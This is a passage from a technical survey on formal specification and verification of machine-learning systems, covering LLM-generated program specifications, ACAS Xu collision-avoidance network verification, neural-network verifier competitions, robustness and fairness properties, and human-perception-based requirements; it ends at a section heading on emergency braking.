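SpecGuard's first step has a language model write a formal specification, and two results from 2026 give very different impressions of how well models do this. Biyani and Dvijotham tested their specification writer on 187 short programming problems that already had human-written specifications. For 180 of them (96.3%), Lean proved the generated specification equivalent to the human-written one.

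Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models for specifications of 164 short functions in the proof assistant Rocq. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.05%, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22%. To succeed, a specification had to accept every correct pair of input and output (about 756 per function on average) and reject ten wrong pairs, made by running deliberately broken versions of the function. The wrong pairs can expose specifications that allow too much. For a function that should return the largest number in a list, a specification that only required the result to be in the list would accept 1 for the list 1, 2, 3.

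Much of the difference comes from the scoring. A specification counted as accepting a pair only if a language model could prove that it did and Rocq verified the proof. When Yang and colleagues applied the same test to specifications written by experts, the best model completed all the proofs for only 30.49% of the functions. A score of 28.05% is therefore close to what correct specifications would achieve, and the score depends on skill at proving as well as at specifying. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and SpecGuard used newer ones.

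Both tests used short functions with clear descriptions, which are much easier to specify than a change to a large program like Django. Even so, the experts needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for the 164 functions.

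## A trained model with known right answers: aircraft collision avoidance

Training a model towards a specification doesn't guarantee that the model meets it, so engineers who need a guarantee have to verify the trained model. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the most popular test cases for this kind of verification. Its neural networks are unusual because the right answers were known before training.

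### A table and its 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu started from an explicit model of an encounter between two aircraft, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the available actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and the costs of bad outcomes. From this model, an algorithm called dynamic programming computes a score for every action in every situation and stores the scores in a lookup table. Seven inputs describe a situation:

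- ρ: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ: the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ: the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int: the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, in feet per second
- τ: the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, in seconds
- a_prev: the previous advisory

The system chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. It finds the situation in its table nearest to the current one and issues the advisory with the best score, so the table is a complete specification of which advisory to issue.

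The table is too large for the aircraft. It holds five scores for each of 120 million situations and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned the original by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and older ones need a version below about 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time, so getting an answer is slightly faster than a table lookup.

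The complete specification also influenced the training objective. The best and second-best advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can swap them. Trained with the usual squared-error loss, the single large network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. A modified loss that penalized errors more heavily if they could change the ranking raised this to 90–94%.

Even a complete specification can be wrong. With the original table, the system too often declared an encounter clear and then had to order another turn, so the designers changed the table's scores. In ten million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.01472% with the revised table and 0.01451% with the final networks. The difference of about 21 near collisions could easily be chance, but the networks' departures from the table at least did not make flights noticeably less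 safe on average.

### Ten properties of single outputs

Simulations cannot cover every distance, angle and speed that the networks accept. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that cover whole ranges of inputs, and built a solver to check them. Their third property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the best score

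The angles are in radians, so a ψ of about 3.14 means that the intruder is flying in the opposite direction. The precondition is a box, with a separate range for each input. It leaves out τ and a_prev because they determine which network runs, and the property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The property is a partial specification because it requires one of the four turns but doesn't specify which.

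The solver searches the box for a violation, which here is an input that gives "clear of conflict" the best score. Each network contains 300 nodes that compute max(0, z) of a sum z. A node is "on" if it returns z and "off" if it returns zero. Once the solver fixes every node as on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the standard simplex algorithm can solve them. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to try.

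Reluplex avoids most of these choices by letting equations fail temporarily and repairing them one at a time. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network:

z₁ = x and h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = −x and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the solver has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero, which makes y too small, so it sets y to 0.5. Then y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so the solver raises h₁ to 0.5. This breaks the equation for h₁, so it raises z₁ to 0.5, and then x to match. Finally, it sets z₂ to −0.5, and h₂ can stay at zero. All the equations now hold, so the solver has found a solution, x = 0.5, without having to try any node both on and off.

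If a node still needs fixing after five repairs, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the node on and one with it off. It also calculates limits for each node's z. If the input ranges force z to lie between 2 and 5, for example, that node is always on. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes settled all the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

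They obtained the following results:

| Property, in brief | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
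| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. The same, after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near, after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
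| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault because the network disagreed with the table there, and the team planned to retrain the network. They decided that property 2 was too strict. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, which can make "clear" the worst option even when the intruder is far away, and the team considered this acceptable. A small doubt remains about the proofs because Reluplex itself calculates with rounded numbers.

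Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the annual contest for these tools. ACAS Xu is still a standard benchmark there, and queries can take seconds. The rules limit the combined time for all queries in a benchmark to six hours, while Reluplex needed 50 hours for property 6 on one network. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since entrants could use a graphics processor or 64 virtual processors.

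### Why these properties do not keep aircraft apart

At the lowest speeds that property 3 allows, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so no advisory can prevent one if the aircraft are at the same altitude. A network can satisfy the property and still have failed to advise a turn half a minute earlier, when it would have helped.

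Avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories. Each turn changes the distance and angles that the system receives next, and each new advisory can switch it to a different network. Verifying this closed loop requires both the networks and a model of how the aircraft move.

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed ten encounters this way in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. They calculated every position the aircraft could reach from a small set of starting positions, and verified that the networks guided the aircraft to safety in all ten. In one encounter, an intruder flying at 900 feet per second caught up from behind with an aircraft flying at 463. The results do not extend to other speeds and directions, and a later search found a collision with a slower aircraft in a similar chase.

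### Searching backwards from collisions

That search is the work of Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They set out to prove the networks safe from every starting position and at every speed in the system's range. Their method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network, so that all states in one grid cell produce the same advisory. The search then works backwards:

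1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the two aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on these earlier states, and keep only the states in which a network would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that are left. If none are left, no flight ends in that collision cell. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

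Because of the rounding, a path found this way may not exist in the original system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they repeated the search with a finer grid.

The analysis assumes that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. These assumptions favor the collision avoidance system, so a proof of safety is less informative about real flights. But any collision is stronger evidence against the system, because sensor noise, a slow pilot or a swerving intruder can't have caused it.

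The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and it occurred in the original system too. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail:

- An aircraft flying at 140 feet per second met an intruder flying at 1,113. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the two still came within 309 feet of each other. A longer range might have prevented this.
- An aircraft flying at 114 feet per second was already moving away from the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100. The system turned it back into that path, and caused a collision that would not have happened without it.
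- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second kept turning right as an intruder approached its altitude. They ended up 498.5 feet apart, barely close enough to count as a collision.
- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second passed directly behind a slower aircraft, and the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right. In that direction the angle θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers, which probably caused the eventual collision.

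Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft stayed at the same altitude as each other, and found about 17 collisions per batch. None involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882. When altitudes changed, they found only about one collision in every 14 batches.

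Since most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran required the aircraft to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Under this restriction they proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe, by checking 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. The proof does not cover the original networks without rounding. It also checks for collisions only once per second, so two aircraft closing head-on at up to 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. When they lowered the speed range to 950–1,000 feet per second, the proof failed and they found the collision at 964 feet per second.

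The networks are an early prototype, and Bak and Tran did not analyse the original table. The collisions are therefore evidence against those networks, but they don't show that the table or later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. If the designers added the rounding step to the real system, the proof would apply to it directly. But as Bak and Tran note, a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the network was meant to replace.

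### Compressing the table without learning

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller way to store the table without changing its advisories. A binary decision diagram reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's binary digits. Where two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This saves a lot of space because large regions of the table have the same advisory.

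Each of the five previous advisories has its own table, which takes up 944 megabytes. The corresponding diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes. The five diagrams together need about 12 megabytes, well below the 120-megabyte limit that Julian and colleagues gave for older aircraft computers. The networks are smaller, at about half a megabyte per table, but they are slower. On a desktop computer, a diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average to produce an advisory, and a network took 1.58. An exhaustive comparison confirmed that the diagrams give the same advisory as the tables at every grid point.

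The networks do not match the tables nearly as well. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 and found that they agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states where the right advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57–70% of those that require a turn. Some of this mismatch may come from a different version of the table, since the tables in this test have almost 90 million situations each and the one Julian and colleagues described has 120 million in total.

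Boniol and colleagues also checked the properties from the Reluplex paper on the tables. They report that four fail for some previous advisories, and ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth. These failures are weaker evidence of a conflict than they seem. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams don't store, so the researchers presumably tested a version based on advisories. Properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had not included. Property 8 holds on the relevant table, which fits the earlier finding that the network had departed from that table.

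The diagrams can handle only one intruder because they discard the scores, which ACAS Xu combines when several intruders are nearby. The networks still have an advantage here because they store the scores compactly, but they did not have to discover the right advisories.

### Weights written from a specification

If a complete specification exists, even a neural network may not need training. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave language models plain-language specifications of exact tasks, such as finding the day of the week for a date, and the models wrote short programs that set every weight of a small network without training data. The researchers proved 12 of 15 such networks correct for every input in a stated range, including the effects of 32-bit rounding. One needed a correction first because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which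 made every date wrong by one day.

Another network checks 16-digit card numbers. The rule doubles every second digit, adds up all the resulting digits, and requires the total to be divisible by 10. There are 10¹⁶ possible numbers, too many to run through the network. But a program can go through the positions one at a time and keep track of the intermediate values the network can reach. There are only 145 of these, so the proof took a tenth of a second.

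A network of the same design, trained on 10.2 million examples, reached 49.3–51.0% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. The rule gives training very little to learn from. If one digit is hidden, exactly one of its ten possible values makes the number valid, so the other 15 digits give no hint of whether the number is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a related result about a family of such rules, but note that it does not strictly imply this failure.

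Their method avoids the difficulty of learning from examples, but they acknowledge that for a rule used by itself, "the program itself is simpler." A written network is useful if the hardware runs only networks, if the rule has to be part of a larger learned model, or if researchers need a test case with known answers.

### Estimating the remaining life of a part

Learning matters more when nobody can supply the right answers in advance. *ForMuLA*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, deals with a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. An airline could use such estimates to replace a bearing or pump when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule. There is no table of right answers to compare the network with, but engineers know some things about how parts wear out.

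Collins also supplied three networks of this kind to the verification competition. They receive 400 to 800 numbers, which are sensor readings from a recent period. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of property for them:

- Robustness: if 2 to 16 of the inputs change by a limited amount, between 5% and 40% depending on the test, the estimate must not change too much.
- Monotonicity: if certain readings shift in one direction, the estimate must move in the expected direction. For example, if stronger vibration is a sign of wear, more of it should not lengthen the estimated life.
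- If-then: when the inputs lie within given ranges, the estimate must lie within a given range too.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near particular recorded inputs, so a proof for one recording does not cover a very different one. A network that always returned the same number of hours could satisfy both properties, like the loan model that refuses everyone. The if-then properties could rule out such a network, but only where engineers know enough about the part to say what the estimate should be.

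## A trained model whose right answers nobody can write down: image recognition

The designers of ACAS Xu had a table of correct advisories before they trained a network, but nobody has such a table for photographs. A colour picture of only 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number has 256 possible values, the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. Nobody knows a formula that identifies the pictures containing a pedestrian, either.

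### Learning for want of a specification

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that developers use machine learning in such cases because "we do not have a specification in the first place". They compare a program that computes taxes with one that writes captions for photographs. A tax return is either right or wrong, and a program that got 98% of returns right would be defective. For captions, developers have some examples of good ones and a panel of people who rate the results and may disagree.

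This makes it hard to build a system from learned parts. In the captioning program, one model detects objects, a second writes 500 candidate sentences and a third chooses the best one. For one photograph, the program produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there, the second model had written an odd sentence, and the third had chosen it. There is no specification for deciding which of the three was at fault. In another case, researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, and the caption got worse because it now mentioned a person who was not in the picture.

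Manufacturers have the same worry. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries, lists "specifiability" among seven main obstacles to certifying systems that use machine learning.

ACAS Xu is a counterexample to any general version of this argument. The argument also applies only to complete specifications. Engineers may still be able to state precise properties of a pedestrian detector even if nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Kästner and colleagues accept this, and mention fairness as a property that engineers can state formally.

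Most partial specifications for learned functions compare the model's answers on two inputs, so nobody has to write down the right answer. Seshia and colleagues collected the main ones in 2018, and their list still covers most of what researchers verify.

### Local robustness

The most popular of these properties is local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a given input do not change the answer. For a fixed image x and a limit ε, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write it as

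for all x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then f(x′) = f(x)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two images, usually the largest change in any single pixel.

Suppose a camera has only two pixels, with brightnesses a and b between 0 and 1. The model computes the score 3a − 2b and answers "pedestrian" if the score is positive. For the image (0.6, 0.3), the score is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the worst case is a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. The score is still 0.7, so the model is robust at this image for ε = 0.1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.3, the worst case is a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. The score is then −0.3, and the model no longer answers "pedestrian". Changing each pixel by up to ε can lower the score by at most 5ε, so the model is robust at this image for every ε below 0.24.

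The calculation does not depend on what was in front of the camera. If the picture shows an empty road, the model is wrong at (0.6, 0.3), and the proof guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer for every similar picture.

A common variant replaces f(x) with the label a person gave the image. This rules out the robust mistake, but only near labelled images.

One might hope to get beyond single images by requiring robustness at every image at once, which Seshia and colleagues call global robustness:

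for all x₁, x₂: if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε then f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂)

The sign ≈ stands for "similar", and whether a useful classifier can satisfy the formula depends on what counts as similar. If ≈ meant "the same class", none could. Steps smaller than ε can turn a picture that the model classifies as "pedestrian" into one that it classifies as "no pedestrian", and the class has to change at one of those steps. In the two-pixel model it changes near (0.4, 0.6), where the score is zero. If ≈ compares scores instead, the formula is satisfiable, since the two-pixel score never changes by more than 0.5 when ε is 0.1. But the formula then permits the change of class that an engineer wanted to exclude.

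Seshia and colleagues also describe a version of local robustness in which each image has a set of forbidden answers. An engineer could use it to forbid a change from "pedestrian" to "clear road" but tolerate one from "pedestrian" to "cyclist".

### What verifiers can prove about images

The two-pixel model has no nodes that compute max(0, z), so its worst case is easy to find. For real networks, the best tools compute a bound on the worst case. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

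y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Each of the two maxima can reach 1, so a tool that bounds them separately can prove only that y ≥ −0.5. A better method bounds each one from above with a straight line. On this range, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so y ≥ 0.5. When the lines are too loose to settle a question, the tool splits the question into cases, as Reluplex does, and draws tighter lines for each.

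A tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, won the latest edition of the annual contest for verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The contest grew from eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues) to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries, in 2026. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the queries (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-placed tool settled 3,108, and its two developers had the coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

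The average hides large differences. These are the winner's results on some of the image benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
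| A simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 (138 million weights) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks chosen as hard to verify | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The people who proposed the benchmarks selected the queries, so these are not success rates for images in general. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images for which a simple method could prove the property, which makes the result look worse. The VGG-16 result looks better than it is because some of its queries change only one pixel.

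The two transformers in this benchmark are much smaller than the ones behind today's language models. They have only about 70,000 weights each and classify about 60% of their test pictures correctly. The permitted change was 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 queries, and the organisers gave it full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. I would not rely on that number, because the proposers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

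Verifiers can give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Earlier contests also accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's limits, so two tools could both be marked right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to meet the input limits exactly and allow a small rounding difference only in the output. Eventually, the organisers want every tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

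Training for robustness also lowers accuracy. One benchmark uses networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a permitted change of two brightness steps out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove the right answer robust for 66.0%. Most people would barely notice a change of even eight steps, but a network of the same design trained for that change classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove the right answer robust for only 35.5%.

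### Shifts, rankings and fairness

A small movement of the camera can be a large change in the pixels. If a row of pixels reads 0, 0, 1, 1 and the scene moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1. One pixel has changed by the whole range from dark to bright, so local robustness does not cover it. For such cases Seshia and colleagues describe semantic invariance. An engineer sorts the inputs into groups X₁, X₂ and so on, and requires the same answer throughout each group:

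for all i and all x₁, x₂ in Xᵢ: f(x₁) = f(x₂)

For a car detector, a group might contain one scene with the car shifted to different places or scaled to different sizes. If shifting the car by one pixel always keeps the image in the same group, then so do a thousand such shifts, and by then the car is out of the picture. Somebody therefore has to set a limit, but a limit such as "while enough of the car is visible" needs the definition that nobody could write.

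Monotonicity, the property from the loan example, requires that x₁ ⪯ x₂ implies f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂). It works well for inputs with a natural order. One benchmark in the 2026 contest includes networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return, which must not give a smaller estimate for a larger input. The winner proved all 194 verification queries in that benchmark, which also covers limits on the prediction error. Pictures rarely have a useful order, since making a picture brighter does not make it more likely to show a pedestrian.

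Fairness comes in several versions. Bollig gives one that fits a verifier. Let K be the set of columns that a loan model may use, and R the set of possible applicants:

for all x, x′ in R: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i in K, then f(x) = f(x′)

Two applicants who differ only in gender must then get the same decision. Demographic parity, which Seshia and colleagues also list, instead compares whole groups:

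P(loan | group A) = P(loan | group B)

Bollig's formula and demographic parity can conflict. If a model uses only income, and 60% of men but 40% of women earn enough for a loan, the model satisfies Bollig's formula but violates demographic parity. The bank cannot determine mathematically which of them it should adopt. A third definition of fairness requires that the decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to another group. Checking this requires a causal model of what else would then have been different.

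All of these require the sensitive attribute to be a column in the data. No pixel in a photograph holds a person's age or skin colour, so an engineer who wants a pedestrian detector to be fair cannot write even the "if" part of Bollig's formula.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

Seshia and colleagues propose to state such properties over a description of the scene. Let s be a list of features, such as where the pedestrian stands, what colour coat they wear and how dark it is, and let R be a procedure that renders s as an image. Robustness then becomes

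for all s, s′: if s ≈ s′ then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

This requirement is much more natural, because small changes now mean a slightly darker coat or a step to the left. It is also easy to define correctness for rendered images, which nobody can do for photographs. The list s records whether there is a pedestrian, so an engineer could require f(R(s)) to agree with it.

Some benchmarks in the 2026 contest already work like this. In one, a network generates a picture of the road with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the distance given to the first network. The winner settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and no verifier can check whether these resemble what a real camera records.

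Another benchmark tests whether an indoor object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 queries and refuted six. But the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, went in the other direction, from the image to the feature. Audi had developed a network that looks at the road and suggests where the car should go next. The researchers wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they considered it practically impossible to write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels. So they trained a small classifier h to recognise such roads from the values in the main network's last layers, and used it as the precondition:

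for all x: if h(x) = 1 then f(x) is not "far left"

The verifier only had to analyse the last layers. It started from the range of values that the training images had produced there, so the proof applies only if later images stay within that range. Under this assumption, Cheng and colleagues proved the property, but they could not prove the stronger one that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends right.

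The weak point is h, a learned function that stands in for the missing definition and has no complete specification either. If h fails to recognise some right-hand bends, the proof does not cover them, and the guarantee becomes statistical and only as good as h. For vehicles in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because the last layers of a steering network discard information not needed for steering.

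### VNN-LIB and CAISAR

Verifiers need these properties in a common format. The contest uses VNN-LIB, in which a query describes the violation to look for. For the two-pixel model with ε = 0.1, the query would be

0.5 ≤ a ≤ 0.7, 0.2 ≤ b ≤ 0.4, y ≤ 0

where y is the score. No numbers satisfy all of this, so the model is robust at that image.

Version 1.0 of the format suited local robustness and little else. It assumed one network with one input and one output, so it had no direct way to state monotonicity or fairness, which compare two runs of the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists further faults: the format had no official grammar, so tools accepted incompatible versions of it; it could not specify whether a number was an exact real or a rounded one; and it had no mathematical definition of what a query meant. Users worked around the one-network limit by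 merging several networks into one before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the merged network is not the one people deploy, and that a verifier cannot reuse its results about one copy for another.

Version 2.0 allows several networks, repeated use of one network and references to a network's inner layers. The whole standard is formalised in the proof assistant Agda. In the 2026 contest, every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 version, and four in a secondary track existed only in that format. Between two and five tools produced results on each of those four. One of the four benchmarks tested monotonicity on the ACAS Xu networks, and the tools refuted all 50 queries.

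CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA List, tackles the problem from above. Engineers write a property in a high-level language, and CAISAR translates it for nine existing verifiers. One of its examples compares two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1:

for all x in [0, 1]⁵: |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ 0.125

This would be useful for someone replacing a large network with a smaller one. CAISAR can build the subtraction into a combined network, so a verifier made for single networks can handle the query. Another example feeds the output of one network into a second and checks the result around every row of a dataset. The language can also express the rescaling that programs often apply to inputs before the network receives them, which a VNN-LIB query leaves out.

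Alberti and colleagues published their criticism of VNN-LIB before version 2.0 removed the limit of one network. CAISAR's language can still express more, because it has "for all" and "there exists" and can refer to datasets. But Roy and colleagues' objection to merged networks seems to apply to it too.

Neither language lets an engineer define a pedestrian. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a condition is still a combination of comparisons between numbers, and an engineer who does not know which pixel values show a person cannot write them down in any notation. Bollig's notes make a similar theoretical point. For networks built from max(0, z), a program can in principle decide every formula in a logic that covers sorting, fairness, robustness and equivalence, but the definition of a dog is missing because nobody can supply one.

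### Nearby sentences

Local robustness for images rests on the sound assumption that changing every pixel by one brightness step leaves a picture of the same thing. Text has no such guarantee, because a program first converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a verifier then works with regions in this space of numbers. A point close to a sentence's embedding may correspond to a sentence with a different meaning, or to no sentence.

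The proposers of safeNLP, the contest's text benchmark, tried to choose its regions carefully. One of its two datasets is about recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other is about medical questions. The proposers generated variants of each relevant sentence with the same meaning, by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They computed a 30-number embedding of each variant and took the smallest box containing these embeddings. The specification requires a small classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box.

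A made-up example with two numbers instead of 30 shows what can go wrong. Suppose "Are you a robot?" has the embedding (0.2, 0.7) and "Am I talking to a machine?" has (0.6, 0.3). The smallest box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in one direction and from 0.3 to 0.7 in the other, so it includes the corner (0.6, 0.7), which is not especially close to either sentence. If "Do you build robots?" lies near that corner, a classifier has to misclassify it to satisfy the specification. If no sentence lies there, a classifier can fail the specification because of an input that no user can type. A rephrasing that nobody generated, such as "Is there a person at the other end?", may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

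The classifiers have one hidden layer of 128 nodes, and the two best tools settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, so computing power is not the obstacle here. But these results don't show how many actual sentences the classifiers get wrong, and the proofs don't cover the much larger model that computes the embeddings.

### People as the specification

If people's judgement is the only available definition of a pedestrian, one could measure that judgement. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose a rule in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image which does not affect people's decisions should not affect the model's either. Unlike local robustness, this rule covers changes that are easy to see. In their examples, people easily recognise a car after a loss of contrast, a strong blur or added noise, but ResNet50, a widely used image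 classifier, failed on all three.

To turn the rule into a specification, they needed a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. They used VIF, an existing score of image quality that is 1 for a picture as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the picture degrades. The visual change is

Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

and it counts as zero if the change is invisible or improves the picture. For one photograph of a car, changing the brightness gave a Δ of 0.507 and blurring gave 0.985.

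They then chose which kinds of image change to study. They started with a checklist of 1,470 computer-vision hazards, kept the 954 that a change to a single image can represent, and compared these with 50 image transformations from existing software. They removed transformations that were irrelevant to safety, could not vary continuously or duplicated another hazard, which left eight: colour shifts, contrast, blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, compression and noise.

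About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars in changed images. From their answers, Hu and colleagues estimated how large Δ can become before people's performance suffers. For frost, this gave two requirements:

- For changes up to Δ = 0.84, the model must be right at least as often as on the original images.
- For changes up to Δ = 0.91, frost must not reduce the share of images for which the model keeps its original answer.

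A program can check both requirements by generating frosted images within the limit and running the model on them. Hu and colleagues did this for 13 trained classifiers and found reliability problems that other methods had missed. The requirements concern only the model's inputs and outputs, so engineers can reuse them when a new type of network replaces the old one.

The proposal goes further than local robustness because it ties the permitted change to something people care about. It is also weaker in some respects, since its requirements are about averages over many images and are checked only on a sample. A model can satisfy them and still fail to detect a particular pedestrian in light frost.

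The requirements are also relative to the model's own performance, so a model that recognises 60% of cars in clear pictures passes if it recognises 60% in frosted pictures. The first requirement still needs labelled images.

The measure Δ only suits changes that resemble blurring, dimming or noise, not changes such as a van parked in front of a pedestrian or an unusual costume. The thresholds come from an experiment with pictures of cars, so another task would require a new experiment.

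People may also be the wrong standard. Drivers overlook pedestrians at night, and a carmaker may want a detector that does better. Hu and colleagues reasonably treat human performance as a minimum, but their specification then doesn't define how much better is good enough. It also doesn't distinguish missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead from missing one on the far side of a park. Seshia and colleagues make this criticism of robustness in general, arguing that some misclassifications matter far more than others, depending on how the rest of the system uses the answer.

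## Requirements on the whole system: emergency braking and aircraft taxiing

Because there is no formal definition of a pedestrian, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that engineers formally specify what the whole car must do, rather than what the detector must do. They call this an end-to-end specification and expect it to be easier to write than one for the detector in most cases.

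### The braking formula

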